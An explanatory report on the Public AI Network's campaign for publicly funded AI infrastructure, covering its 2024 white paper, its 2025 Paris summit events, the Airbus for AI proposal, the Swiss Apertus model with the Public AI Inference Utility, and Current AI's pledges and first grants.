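# The Public AI Network and the campaign for publicly funded AI at the 2025 Paris summit

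## The Public AI Network and its 2024 white paper

The Public AI Network, begun in 2023, is a coalition of researchers, civil society groups and technologists. It wants societies to build and run AI as public infrastructure, much as they do libraries, postal services and power grids. The coalition uses the term "public AI" for AI that is open to all, under ultimate public control and permanently a public good. It publishes proposals, holds meetings and presses governments to fund AI that anyone can use, but it is not itself a government body or a funder.

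The network took its case to the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and India chaired it jointly, and participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Britain had hosted the first summit in the series in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea, in Seoul, in May 2024. The law firm Akin, in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), listed the five themes of the Paris meeting: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. The public interest theme's stated aim was to "define, build and deliver critical open public infrastructure" for AI, which is close to the network's own programme. But public AI in the network's sense also requires public control,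 which is not necessary for a private company to serve the public interest.

### How the coalition formed

The idea for the network took shape in the summer of 2023 at DWeb Camp, the Internet Archive's conference on the decentralised web, held in a Californian redwood forest. Joshua Tan of Metagov (a US nonprofit concerned with digital governance), Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge (a US technology policy advocacy group) and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project had been working separately on related projects and began talking there. They met again later that summer to lay the groundwork for a white paper, and opened a Slack workspace in the autumn. This account comes from Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025). Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, joined through B Cavello, its director of emerging technologies, who sat on Metagov's board.

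Private foundations have paid for much of the campaign. In late 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation, which was supporting coalitions in neglected areas of AI policy, provided money for organising. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also contributed. Aspen Digital used the grants to bring together more than 150 people from over 100 organisations at five in-person meetings, and to run weekly calls among the core members. By October 2025 the network had more than 350 members.

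Public Knowledge's *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan*, a submission on US AI policy, gives some idea of who belongs to the network. It names participants from Public Knowledge, Metagov, Aspen Digital, Simon Fraser University in Canada, and two smaller groups, CyberKind AI and the Solarpunk AI Initiative.

### Where the phrase came from

The network's white paper credits the term "public AI" to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who published *Build AI by the People, for the People* in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. They proposed a US federal programme to develop reusable language models under political oversight. They wrote that the computing for a single training run of a competitive model cost more than $100 million, which was beyond most organisations but well within a government's reach. The government could do without its own chip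 factories and data centres, but it would need to own the model, because licensing one from a technology company would give the public little insight into how the company trained it and little say over the result.

That November, Tan and three academic researchers defined public AI in *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) as publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". This definition excludes a model that a charity pays for, or one that a company runs under contract without public governance. The white paper of the following year used a considerably looser definition.

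### The case against leaving it to the market

The Public AI Network released *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* at the Library of Congress in Washington in August 2024, before 79 attendees, and published a revised version in October. Its eight authors came from Metagov, the Aspen Institute, Public Knowledge, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Chatham House and a small studio, but wrote in a personal capacity.

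The white paper's argument starts with the costs of AI. A firm must pay heavily for computing power, good data, specialist staff and legal compliance before it has a single customer. Once it has customers, their questions and corrections help it improve the model, which attracts more customers. High entry costs and a growing advantage for the leader are typical of a natural monopoly, a market in which one or a few large suppliers tend to drive out the rest. The white paper argues that social media, web search and app stores developed this way, offering cheap or free services until users could not easily leave, then raising prices or lowering quality. Its example is Apple, which takes a 30 per cent cut through its App Store.

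The white paper argues that regulation is insufficient because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can draft rules, regulators know less than the firms they oversee, and a firm that dislikes a rule can leave the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it declined to release a multimodal model in the European Union. It also argues that regulation may let a society slow AI down but does not let citizens direct its development. A rule can forbid a harmful product, for example, but it cannot produce a good medical model for a language with few speakers. Vincent and colleagues had earlier argued that a government that builds AI gains practical knowledge it can use to regulate. Neither they nor the Public AI Network want to drop regulation. A public alternative might even strengthen it, since a firm's threat to leave the market carries less weight when users have another option.

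The argument about steering is stronger than the argument about monopoly. On monopoly, the white paper relies mainly on analogy with earlier platforms, which the market since 2024 has not clearly followed. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a position paper updated for a 2026 conference, acknowledges the opposing view that OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have made advanced models available cheaply or free, with costs dropping fast. It responds that such access can disappear, citing a report that Meta was turning towards closed models after Llama 4 and the decision by the Chinese company Alibaba in April 2026 to end free access to its Qwen Code tool. These cases show that a company can withdraw a free product whenever it likes, but they do not show a monopoly, because in 2026 a user who lost one such product could still move to another.

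### Three requirements

The white paper defines public AI by three requirements. The network insists on all three because it expects companies to borrow the vocabulary while keeping control, as it thinks has already happened with "open" and "democratic" AI.

Public access means that everyone can use essential AI capabilities free or at cost. Publishing the code is not enough, since people may lack the computers to run it, or the service may not work in their language. The white paper's precedents are the flat postal rate that the United States adopted in 1851 and Britain's National Health Service. Where the service is free, someone other than the user has to pay for it. The requirement doesn't specify who should own the service, and it leaves societies to decide which capabilities are essential, a choice the white paper treats as part of the process.

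In the white paper, public accountability means control over AI development. The public interest must come first in each important decision, from planning through to monitoring, and there must be mechanisms that make developers change course when the public objects. The paper calls for binding oversight, not just consultation. In a healthy democracy, a public regulator could provide this oversight, or a public institution could develop the AI itself. The paper also mentions data trusts (bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it concerns) and citizens' assemblies. The model it favours most is the BBC, with its public-interest charter. Accountability could also mean omitting features useful for disinformation or not sharing data with advertisers.

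Most of the white paper's financial content falls under its requirement of permanent public goods, which the August version called "Permanently Public". A public AI system must have lasting funding, and no private owner may later restrict access to it. The paper cites Twitter and Reddit as warnings, because users spent years building what looked like a commons until the owners needed a return. According to the paper, public ownership used to solve this problem but may not be feasible everywhere. The paper therefore allows other arrangements, and treats the cost of building a system separately from the cost of running it.

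According to the white paper, a state can invest directly in building public AI and has the means to match private capital. Philanthropic money and public-private partnerships are also acceptable if some mechanism stops the private funder from blocking public accountability or enclosing the result later. One possibility is a company in which a representative deliberative body makes the decisions instead of the shareholders, so that investors could earn money without gaining control. For running costs, the white paper suggests transparent fees that cover expenses with little overhead, subsidies for disadvantaged groups, or different prices for different levels of capability.

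Running costs matter more for AI than for ordinary software. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The weights are then close to a pure public good, because one person's use does not reduce another's and nobody is shut out. But running a large model takes scarce, expensive processors. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide. According to the white paper, builders of public models who have no public computers to run them on must release them openly to make them accessible at all, and commercial hosting firms can then profit from the models while the builders keep looking for grants.

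### What public money would buy

The white paper sorts possible investments into three groups by their relation to the existing market. Horizontal platforms are public options for single layers of the AI stack, the components an AI service needs, from computing power up to oversight. Vertical platforms are complete services that would compete with ChatGPT or Claude. New public goods are systems that companies have little reason to build. The table below condenses the white paper's chart of what existed in 2024.

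| Area of investment | Private providers | Public providers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | NAIRR, Empire AI |
| Expert datasets | Scale AI; most not disclosed | None, yet |
| Foundation models | ChatGPT, Llama, Claude | GPT-SW3, Falcon, SEA-LION |
| Marketplaces for applications | OpenAI's GPTs, Salesforce | None, yet |
| Auditing and governance | Details not disclosed | UK AI Safety Institute |
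| Complete services | OpenAI, Anthropic | None, yet |
| AI doctor service | A gap in the market | None, yet |

Public computing power is the simplest horizontal case. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US pilot programme, gives researchers access to computers, datasets and models. A university team or small firm that couldn't afford a large cluster of processors gets time on a shared one. One family of public language models is SEA-LION, which a Singaporean state programme trains for Southeast Asian languages. Standards are another horizontal case. The Public AI Network would like governments to back standards for AI similar to TCP/IP, the protocols that divided the early internet into layers on which different organisations could build.

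A vertical platform would be a public utility for AI, serving consumers directly as the US Postal Service does. The white paper concedes that starting one might take an up-front investment on the scale of a traditional utility, though public computers, data and models in the lower layers would reduce the cost. Its main example of a new public good is the AI doctor. Hospitals hesitate to share records with a company, but a clear public purpose might persuade them to pool the data such a system needs. The finished service could reach places with few physicians.

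The Public AI Inference Utility, the network's sister project, has since met the access requirement by letting people use publicly built models without charge. ("Inference" means running a trained model to answer requests.) According to Tan and colleagues, it is the main service running Apertus, a Swiss public model. The other two requirements are harder to meet. The utility relies on donated computing power, and its *About us* page lists Metagov as its fiscal sponsor and Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as its funders. Donations can stop, and a nonprofit that answers to its sponsor and donors falls short of ultimate public control.

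### What the white paper leaves open

"Public" in the white paper does not always mean state-owned. The paper gives states the leading role but deliberately keeps the word broad enough to hold a coalition together. The hope, stated in a footnote, is that the word can be "vague but exciting", a phrase from the history of the World Wide Web. In a post comparing public AI with public health, Aspen Digital also applies the term broadly, to Empire AI, a partnership between New York and universities in the state, and to SEA-LION, which it describes as a coalition of governments and private entities. By 2026 Tan and colleagues had written into their principles that nonprofits and universities can provide public AI, and that private firms should make commitments on openness and safety.

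The chart is broad enough to include projects that don't seem to meet all three of the white paper's requirements. Falcon, one of its three public models, comes from a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government. The state paid for it and released it for others to use, but the public there doesn't seem to have the ultimate control that the white paper demands. The chart seems to sort projects by sponsor, and applying all three requirements strictly would probably exclude several more entries.

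The white paper also contains no budget. Its single appendix describes four projects in Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, but the only figure it gives for resources is the Swiss commitment of over ten million hours of processor time. The white paper does not estimate the cost of a public utility or the annual expense of keeping a model current, and it does not assign a share to any government. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, had estimated the cost of a training run.

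### A second railway

On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the journalist Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of *Wired*, raised an awkward question about public AI in the newsletter Futurepolis. Lichfield was sympathetic and had learned about the subject from members of the network. The World Economic Forum republished the post, *So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI?*, as *Public AI infrastructure* (2025).

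Governments have usually built infrastructure where private companies left a gap, such as power lines to farms or subsidised branch railways to remote towns. AI, by contrast, was soon available almost everywhere, often free and in many versions. Lichfield wrote that building public AI now is like laying a whole railway network beside one that already runs. Lichfield also imagined a state supermarket chain selling healthy food at cost in every town. It might improve what private shops sell and pay for itself in lower medical bills, but no government would try it.

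The objection applies to only part of the white paper. In Lichfield's terms, an AI doctor or a model for a neglected language is a branch line. Public computing power is closer to publicly owned track, a comparison the white paper itself makes, because private firms could use it. Only the complete public service would be a second railway, and the Public AI Network has to show that this duplication is worth paying for.

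The white paper defends public AI partly as a price and quality floor, meaning a guaranteed minimum for users. If a decent public service is available at cost, private firms cannot charge much more for something no better, so public AI can benefit even people who never use it. Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* likewise presents the public option as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement. The white paper also warns of lock-in. It treats today's low prices as an early stage, and argues that a society that waits for them to rise will start building only after its schools and businesses depend on private services. Lichfield partly agrees, comparing public AI to a post office that keeps delivering if private couriers abandon an area. Public AI could also develop in directions that private AI does not, because citizens would have a say in its development, which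 competition among private firms cannot give them.

All of this depends on the public service being good enough to use. Vincent and colleagues warned in 2023 that public AI must be competitive with private options "or risk irrelevance", even if it still taught governments something. The evidence so far is mixed. Tan and colleagues call the models of OpenEuroLLM, a large publicly funded European project, unremarkable compared with the leading open model families. In January 2026 Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, against 900,000 for the nonprofit-built Pythia. CLAP, a model linking language and sound that the nonprofit LAION trained on public supercomputers, had 14 million. That is a success, but CLAP is a specialised component for developers, so its popularity is little evidence of whether a public chatbot could put competitive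 pressure on OpenAI.

Some critics also still object to public AI on principle. After the commentator Ezra Klein proposed a government-developed public option, the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacked the idea, citing public scepticism that the government can even regulate AI. Schneier and Sanders had conceded in 2023 that a public model might be worse and slower to improve, but thought wide access outweighed these drawbacks. Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope to counter the charge of inefficiency.

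Lichfield also doubted whether anyone would pay for public AI. The European Union had reportedly just put $56 million into an open-source model, while one study estimated that a "CERN for AI", a shared research centre modelled on the European physics laboratory, would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. The white paper suggests redirecting what governments already spend on licences for private models, and expects a public utility to earn revenue by competing in the open market. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of private firms giving their products away and absorbing the losses. A public service that charged enough to cover its costs could not undercut free products, so a government would have to subsidise it for as long as those products stayed free.

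## The coalition's Paris events and its later proposals

The AI Action Summit put the Public AI Network close to the governments that would have to pay such a subsidy, but the network's events there mostly brought together people who were already building public AI.

### Meetings in Paris

The most formal event was the Public AI Congress, a 90-minute official side event at the École normale supérieure on 11 February 2025, the summit's second day. The programme, the Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress* (2025), lists seven organisers: Chatham House, the Stichting Internet Archive, Aspen Digital, the AI Objectives Institute, Public Knowledge, Metagov and Open Future, a European think tank. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, chaired the congress. Five speakers ran or represented public projects: Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, Adriana Groh of Germany's Sovereign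 Tech Agency, Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center in Switzerland, Marta Villegas of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Petri Myllymäki of the Ellis Institute in Finland. Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson spoke for Metagov.

The speakers were to describe what had worked in their own projects and then hold a roundtable on shared problems. The organisers hoped they would agree on next steps and find joint work in areas such as computing power, data, models and auditing. Tickets ran out, and the Public AI Network limited attendance to invited guests, citing the "strategic nature of the discussions" on its *Public AI Congress Waitlist* page. The programme named no ministers.

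Aspen Digital and the Stichting Internet Archive also hosted Public AI House, a gathering space for researchers, advocates and builders. Aspen Digital held a workshop on whether AI complements or replaces workers. A follow-up retreat took place in Joigny, a town in Burgundy.

None of these meetings seems to have led to a published agreement or a pledge of money, though that may partly reflect poor record-keeping. Aspen Digital wrote in October 2025 that it had struggled to track the results of its meetings. It had usually surveyed participants straight afterwards, and concluded that it should survey them again three to six months later. It also said its network-building had led to several new collaborations, but named none that began in Paris.

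Lichfield's article for the World Economic Forum, written days before the summit, is the closest thing to a list of the network's demands. Members were planning to propose a handful of "moonshots". The main one was an open-source language model. The others were a "library of Alexandria" of public training data, a "CERN for AI" with massive computing power, and frameworks for governance and regulation. The network's advocacy in Paris consisted of bringing people together, and it does not seem to have published these proposals at the summit or any other statement addressed to the governments there.

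Other civil society groups had little more influence on the official texts. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open copyright licences, spoke on a panel about international AI governance but had no part in drafting declarations. *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025), which it published a week later, called the political statements about the public interest "repeated but vague". Creative Commons welcomed the foundations' new money but wrote that philanthropy "is not a business model" for something about to become ubiquitous infrastructure. Like the network, it wanted governments to invest in computing power, training and openly licensed data.

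### Narrowing the request

In 2025, the network submitted comments to the US government on a planned national AI action plan, for which the White House science office had invited submissions. According to Public Knowledge's one-sentence summary, the network asked the government to focus on developing the physical and digital infrastructure for public AI. This request was still about as broad as the 2024 white paper.

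Allies set a more exact target in *Public AI – White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published in May 2025. Felix Sieker works for the foundation and Alek Tarkowski for Open Future, one of the organisers of the Paris Congress. The other two authors came from the Digital Public Goods Alliance and the Oxford Internet Institute. Jackson reviewed the text for the Public AI Network, but it is not the network's own paper.

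Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that at least one fully open-source model always exists with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary systems. "Fully open" means that the developers release the training code, data and documentation along with the weights, all under free licences. Most models that companies call open do not qualify, because the companies publish only the weights. The paper recommends spending on open models and the software around them, on public computing power, and on enough skilled people to build and use the models. It proposes that new public institutions coordinate this work, which would include smaller specialised models as well as the leading "capstone" model.

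Building one model is a far smaller undertaking than the parallel railway that Lichfield described. But a model that approaches the frontier one year falls behind the next unless someone pays to train its successor, so the proposal is a request for permanent funding, even though it can sound like a single project.

Sieker and colleagues also replace the network's pass-or-fail requirements with a "gradient of publicness", which ranks projects by how open and accessible they are, what public purpose they serve and who controls them.

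| Level | Type of provision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial components that anyone can use | Meta's PyTorch software |
| 2 | Commercial platforms that also serve public goals | Hugging Face Hub |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | EU AI Factories |
| 4 | Publicly funded datasets, benchmarks and tools | Mozilla's Common Voice |
| 5 | Complete open systems that rely on commercial computing | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
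| 6 | Complete systems with public data, models and computing | Spain's ALIA |

A ranking suits the real projects better than a strict test, and it lets a funder ask what would move a project up a level. But the criteria leave out lasting provision, the network's third requirement, so a project could reach the top level on a grant that ends next year.

### An Airbus for AI

The coalition's core members made a proposal in August 2025 in a policy brief, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). Tan and Jackson of Metagov wrote it with Robin Berjon, an independent researcher and Metagov fellow, and Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge. They published it under their own names rather than the network's.

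The coalition's later proposals address "middle powers", countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain that have talent and money but no AI firm to match the American and Chinese leaders. Some of these countries back a private champion. The brief gives reasons to doubt that this works. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market in France, its home country, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent worldwide. A foreign company may also buy the champion, as the American chipmaker AMD did with Finland's Silo AI after Silo had benefited from public supercomputers.

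Other countries pay national laboratories to build models. According to Tan, Jackson and colleagues, these laboratories have some of the world's most powerful computers but lack risk capital and people who can turn a model into a product, and they are very cautious about legal risks such as copyright. They write that this has produced publicly funded models "that are not actually being used", including Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Spain's Salamandra, which Sahlgren and Villegas, two of the speakers at the Paris Congress, had helped to build. The Congress was meant to share success stories, but six months later its organisers were describing the same projects as a dead end unless they joined forces. They thank Sahlgren for his comments.

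The proposed Public AI Company is modelled on Airbus, which France and Germany set up to compete with Boeing and which Britain and Spain later joined. Each country would choose a national entity, which could be a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or a private firm such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere. These entities would share computing power and work together on pre-training, the most expensive step, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. They would sell under one brand through one programming interface. Each entity would adapt the shared model to its country's languages and run it in local data centres. The proposal compares the entities to national airlines, which operate aircraft that a joint manufacturer designs.

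The brief estimates costs only for a first version, which ten people could produce in three months, working with two laboratories and using about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), worth roughly $150,000. It would run existing open models, because the authors do not think the company should start by training a $2 billion frontier model. They do not estimate the cost of the full company or say how countries would divide it. They write that a public investment of $30 million in a model or $500 million in a data centre does not meaningfully compete with the leaders, which implies that the eventual cost would be far higher.

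The proposed company is meant to move as fast as a single laboratory. It would start with a few members, have no permanent national quotas and let managers base decisions on customers' needs, "not political favor". Its legal form is undecided and could be a merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a looser federation or a custom arrangement. The company would also have clear milestones and a plan for shutting down if it fails to deliver.

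These are sensible precautions for a business, and the brief cites Gaia-X, a troubled European cloud project, as a warning of the damage politics can do. They fit less well with the coalition's 2024 requirements. A company insulated from politicians needs another way to answer to the public, and the brief offers little beyond the example of transparent governance at CERN and the European Space Agency. It also describes support for national champions such as Mistral as bringing "no public accountability", yet its plan would admit the same firms as members. A planned shutdown is also hard to reconcile with a promise of permanent provision.

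The comparison with Airbus is weakest on demand. In the 1960s the buyers of airliners were a few airlines and armed forces, many of them state-controlled, so governments could guarantee sales. The proposal acknowledges that AI has hundreds of millions of scattered users, and concludes that industrial policy for AI will have to rely on the supply side, meaning computing power, talent and models. But it also says that middle powers already supply models that nobody uses. Its better answer is for governments to commit in advance to buying from the company and to encourage public services to use its models.

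An appendix describes how an AI company could earn lasting revenue as a regulated utility. A regulated water or power company earns a permitted return on the value of its pipes or wires, and the regulator caps what customers pay. For AI, the assets would be computing clusters, research infrastructure and shared data, and the company would have to provide everyone with an affordable service. Because AI models become outdated much faster than dams, the appendix suggests letting the company recover its costs over two or three years. The brief leaves each country to decide whether to adopt this arrangement. It would be hard to sustain without public money because users of a public chatbot could easily switch to a private one, while a water company's customers have no alternative.

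### Apertus and the Public AI Inference Utility

The first version described in the brief, a service for existing public models, appeared within weeks. On 2 September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open language model. The Public AI Inference Utility launched alongside Apertus and was its official international deployer.

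Apertus is public at almost every stage of its production. *Apertus* (2025), from USI, the university in Lugano, where the supercomputer is located, reports that the Swiss Confederation funded and supported the model. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss engineering academy SATW, reports that training took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and that the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs. The developers published the weights, the code and the training data, about 40 per cent of which is in languages other than English. The model has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

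The Swiss institutions did not release a service that ordinary people could use. Supercomputing centres run large scientific jobs and are not set up to answer questions from the public around the clock. In Switzerland, the telecoms company Swisscom offered Apertus to business customers. EPFL's *Apertus* announcement directed people elsewhere to the utility.

Users type questions into the utility's chat site, while developers' programs send them through an interface that works like OpenAI's. The utility checks each request against safety rules and passes it to one of several computing clusters, in whichever country has capacity. The cluster runs Apertus and sends back the answer. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), by the team that runs the service, adds that users can inspect the code and that, by default, the utility does not train on their conversations.

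### Who pays for the answers

The team set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours for September 2025, on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That is equivalent to about 160 GPUs running continuously for the month. At the rate in *Airbus for AI*, this computing time would have cost around $170,000, or about $2 million for a year at the same level. Training a leading model costs far more, but this money would be needed every year.

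Partners donated the computing. Some were public bodies, including the Swiss centre, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, AI Singapore and Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, so some public money reached the utility as computing time. The team named Amazon Web Services first among its partners. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Amazon gave about $124,000 in credits over three months for 24 processors in Zurich. After November 2025, with Intel's backing, the utility began using Amazon machines with Intel's ordinary, cheaper processors. These can run the smaller Apertus model and have since hosted Spain's ALIA models and the European model EuroLLM.

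Apertus itself would belong near the top of the Bertelsmann gradient. Using it through Amazon's machines looks more like level 5, where an open system depends on commercial computing. The network's 2024 chart had listed Amazon Web Services as a private provider for which societies needed a public counterpart.

The team knows that donations are not a lasting source of funding. In 2025 it planned to subsidise free access with advertising, offer paid "Plus" and "Pro" tiers, and have states and institutions provide long-term stability. It has not announced any state contract. Public AI's guidance for laboratories, *Become a Model Partner*, encourages them to help find donors before a launch.

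Users have few guarantees. Metagov's *Terms and Privacy* (2025) allowed the nonprofit to suspend or end the service at any time, promised no level of availability and described the service as "a research service, not enterprise infrastructure". These terms are reasonable for a small nonprofit with donated machines, but they would not be acceptable for a water company, which is the team's own comparison.

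### Use by late 2026

Public AI reported in its newsletter that the utility had more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week. It also became a free provider on Hugging Face. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, later reported thousands of active users a day, and thousands at once at peak times, but gave no exact totals. Its writers work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI. Even if the figures are right, the audience is far too small to put pressure on the prices of the big private services.

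Apertus has spread more widely by other routes. Sara Ibrahim (2026) reported in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that developers had downloaded it four million times by September 2026. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions, one of them from Singapore's SEA-LION project. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, many of them sensitive. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes the in-house system the canton is introducing, which keeps the documents and the technology under its control. This is probably the clearest case of a public body relying on a public model, and it does not need the utility. Current AI, the partnership launched at the Paris summit, also built a prototype chatbot on Apertus.

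Quality limits how far this can go. Some early users called Apertus "unusable". An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses the model and praises its translation, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added image understanding and better reasoning. But Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, still found it less faithful to its sources than commercial models and had not used it in any client project.

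The coalition was less visible at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, than in Paris. The event listed for that week, Public AI's *Karaoke Night WHAT*, was an impromptu social evening about 15 minutes' drive from the venue. Public AI also held an event in Zürich that month. Its more substantial work in 2026 was adding models to the utility. The utility depends on public laboratories continuing to train models, and the Swiss team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that this allocation is debated.

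## Current AI, from pledges to spending

On 11 February 2025, the day of the Public AI Congress, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that pays for AI projects in the public interest. Its backers announced an initial $400 million and set a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The initial sum was far beyond the coalition's own means, but it was less than the cost of the $500 million data centre that Tan, Jackson and colleagues later called too small to compete with the leading firms.

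Martin Tisné founded Current AI as an association during the summit and chairs its board, according to a biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. At the time of the summit, he was also France's special envoy for public interest AI and chief executive of the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, according to *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025). The AI Collaborative was one of Current AI's main funders.

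Current AI planned to work on data, openness and accountability. The data work would widen access to useful datasets in fields such as health, education and the media. Openness covered open standards and tools, and accountability covered auditing, transparency and public engagement. Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not computing power. Much of the data needed to help cure cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it in forms the public cannot easily use, and could create more if they protected people's privacy. Tisné also wanted to support smaller models for specific purposes, which use less energy and are easier to deploy safely.

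The Public AI Network also wanted a public library of training data, but it gave at least as much weight to computing power. The case of Apertus supports this emphasis, since the finished model still needed donated processors before the public could use it. A fund that paid only for datasets and tools would leave someone else to run the resulting models, even if Tisné is right about what it takes to build models for neglected purposes.

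### Who promised what

Current AI sorted its backers into four groups. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the MacArthur Foundation's copy of the launch press release, contains the full list.

| Group | Members in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Core partners | The French government; Google and Salesforce; the AI Collaborative; the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations |
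| Country partners | France, Germany, Switzerland, Finland and Slovenia in Europe; Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco in Africa; Chile in South America |
| Supporters | The companies Sakana AI, Pleias, Instacart and Hugging Face; the Norrsken Foundation |
| Champions | Eleven business figures, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Arthur Mensch of Mistral |

The core partners seem to have provided most of the money, and France is the only government among them. Kahn took the label "supporters" as a sign that the companies in that group had committed less. The champions signed an open letter.

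Sources differ on how many governments backed Current AI. In the MacArthur Foundation's copy of the press release, eight governments committed their support before the summit. PR Newswire's version, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), gives the number as ten. The partner list has nine. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported nine but named ten, the extra one being India.

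France and India probably explain the discrepancy. The list of nine becomes eight without France, and Kahn did count France plus eight others. Adding India to the nine makes ten, which fits a May 2025 memo from the French Foreign Ministry. *L'intelligence artificielle* says that ten governments, including India, had signed a charter promising to support Current AI.

A government could sign without paying anything. According to the release, the governments "committed to supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest". Neither version attaches a sum to any country. The ministry's memo gives only a total of €400 million, without a French share. That total looks loosely rounded, since Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted the $400 million to €387 million.

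*A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, a July 2026 article in The Next Web that draws on a TechCrunch interview, puts the French contribution at €100 million. That is about $103 million at Euronews's exchange rate, or roughly a quarter of the total. At the launch, Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital welcomed the number of governments and other funders involved, telling Computer Weekly that "people are putting their hands in their pockets". These press accounts give no amount for any government other than France, including the other eight countries on the partner list.

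The remaining $300 million or so presumably comes mostly from the foundations and companies. In its statement, *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, the MacArthur Foundation called itself a founding partner but did not disclose its contribution. If the French figure is right, taxpayers supplied about a quarter of Current AI's announced money, and perhaps somewhat more if other governments also contributed.

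France may also take years to pay what it promised. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found that the state had used only 35 per cent of its planned €1.1 billion AI budget for 2023–2025 by the end of June 2025, and that most of the programmes had started slowly. The finding shows that French AI spending can fall well behind commitments, but it covers the national strategy as a whole and does not show how much Current AI has received.

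### A slow start

Current AI spent most of its first year setting itself up. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee on 13 May, a closer partnership with Morocco on 2 July and a search for its first chief executive on 16 July. Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. Bdeir had founded littleBits, a company that made electronic building blocks for children, and then led AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

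Bdeir widened the plan beyond the grant-making foundation described in Kahn's account of the launch. In an interview published by Graham in *Open Source Is Mischief*, Bdeir summed up the strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI makes grants, works with other organisations to assemble an open AI stack, from hardware to applications, and tries to turn scattered projects into a movement. Building complete products as well as making grants brings it closer to the vertical platforms in the Public AI Network's white paper.

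In an interview, Bdeir described Current AI as part technology company, part philanthropy and part government organisation, and admitted that this mixture makes it complicated to run. Bdeir thinks safety alone will not persuade governments to support openness, so Current AI appeals to their fear of depending on American technology companies at a time of political tension. That argument may well raise money, but the same fear could also lead a government to spend the money at home.

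France has linked Current AI to its domestic industrial policy. The OECD's *AI Pioneers* (2026) describes a French state competition for breakthrough AI projects, with awards of up to €8 million in the final phase. French applicants may team up with partners elsewhere in Europe, who may seek money from Current AI. The competition favours projects with high economic impact and importance for national sovereignty, a narrower purpose than AI for everyone. The OECD's entry reports no payments under this arrangement.

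### The first grants

Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous Amazonian data within the territory, and software for auditing AI systems.

The choice of languages as a first theme follows from Bdeir's criticism that the large companies build multilingual models to reach new markets without asking the speakers. For some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations became training data before the communities had agreed. Current AI wants communities to help build the systems and to keep their data local. Keeping data local is in tension with its commitment to openness, because a dataset that stays within one territory is not available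 to everyone. Bdeir conceded that no grantee had fully worked out who owns the data, but considered work on that question part of the purpose.

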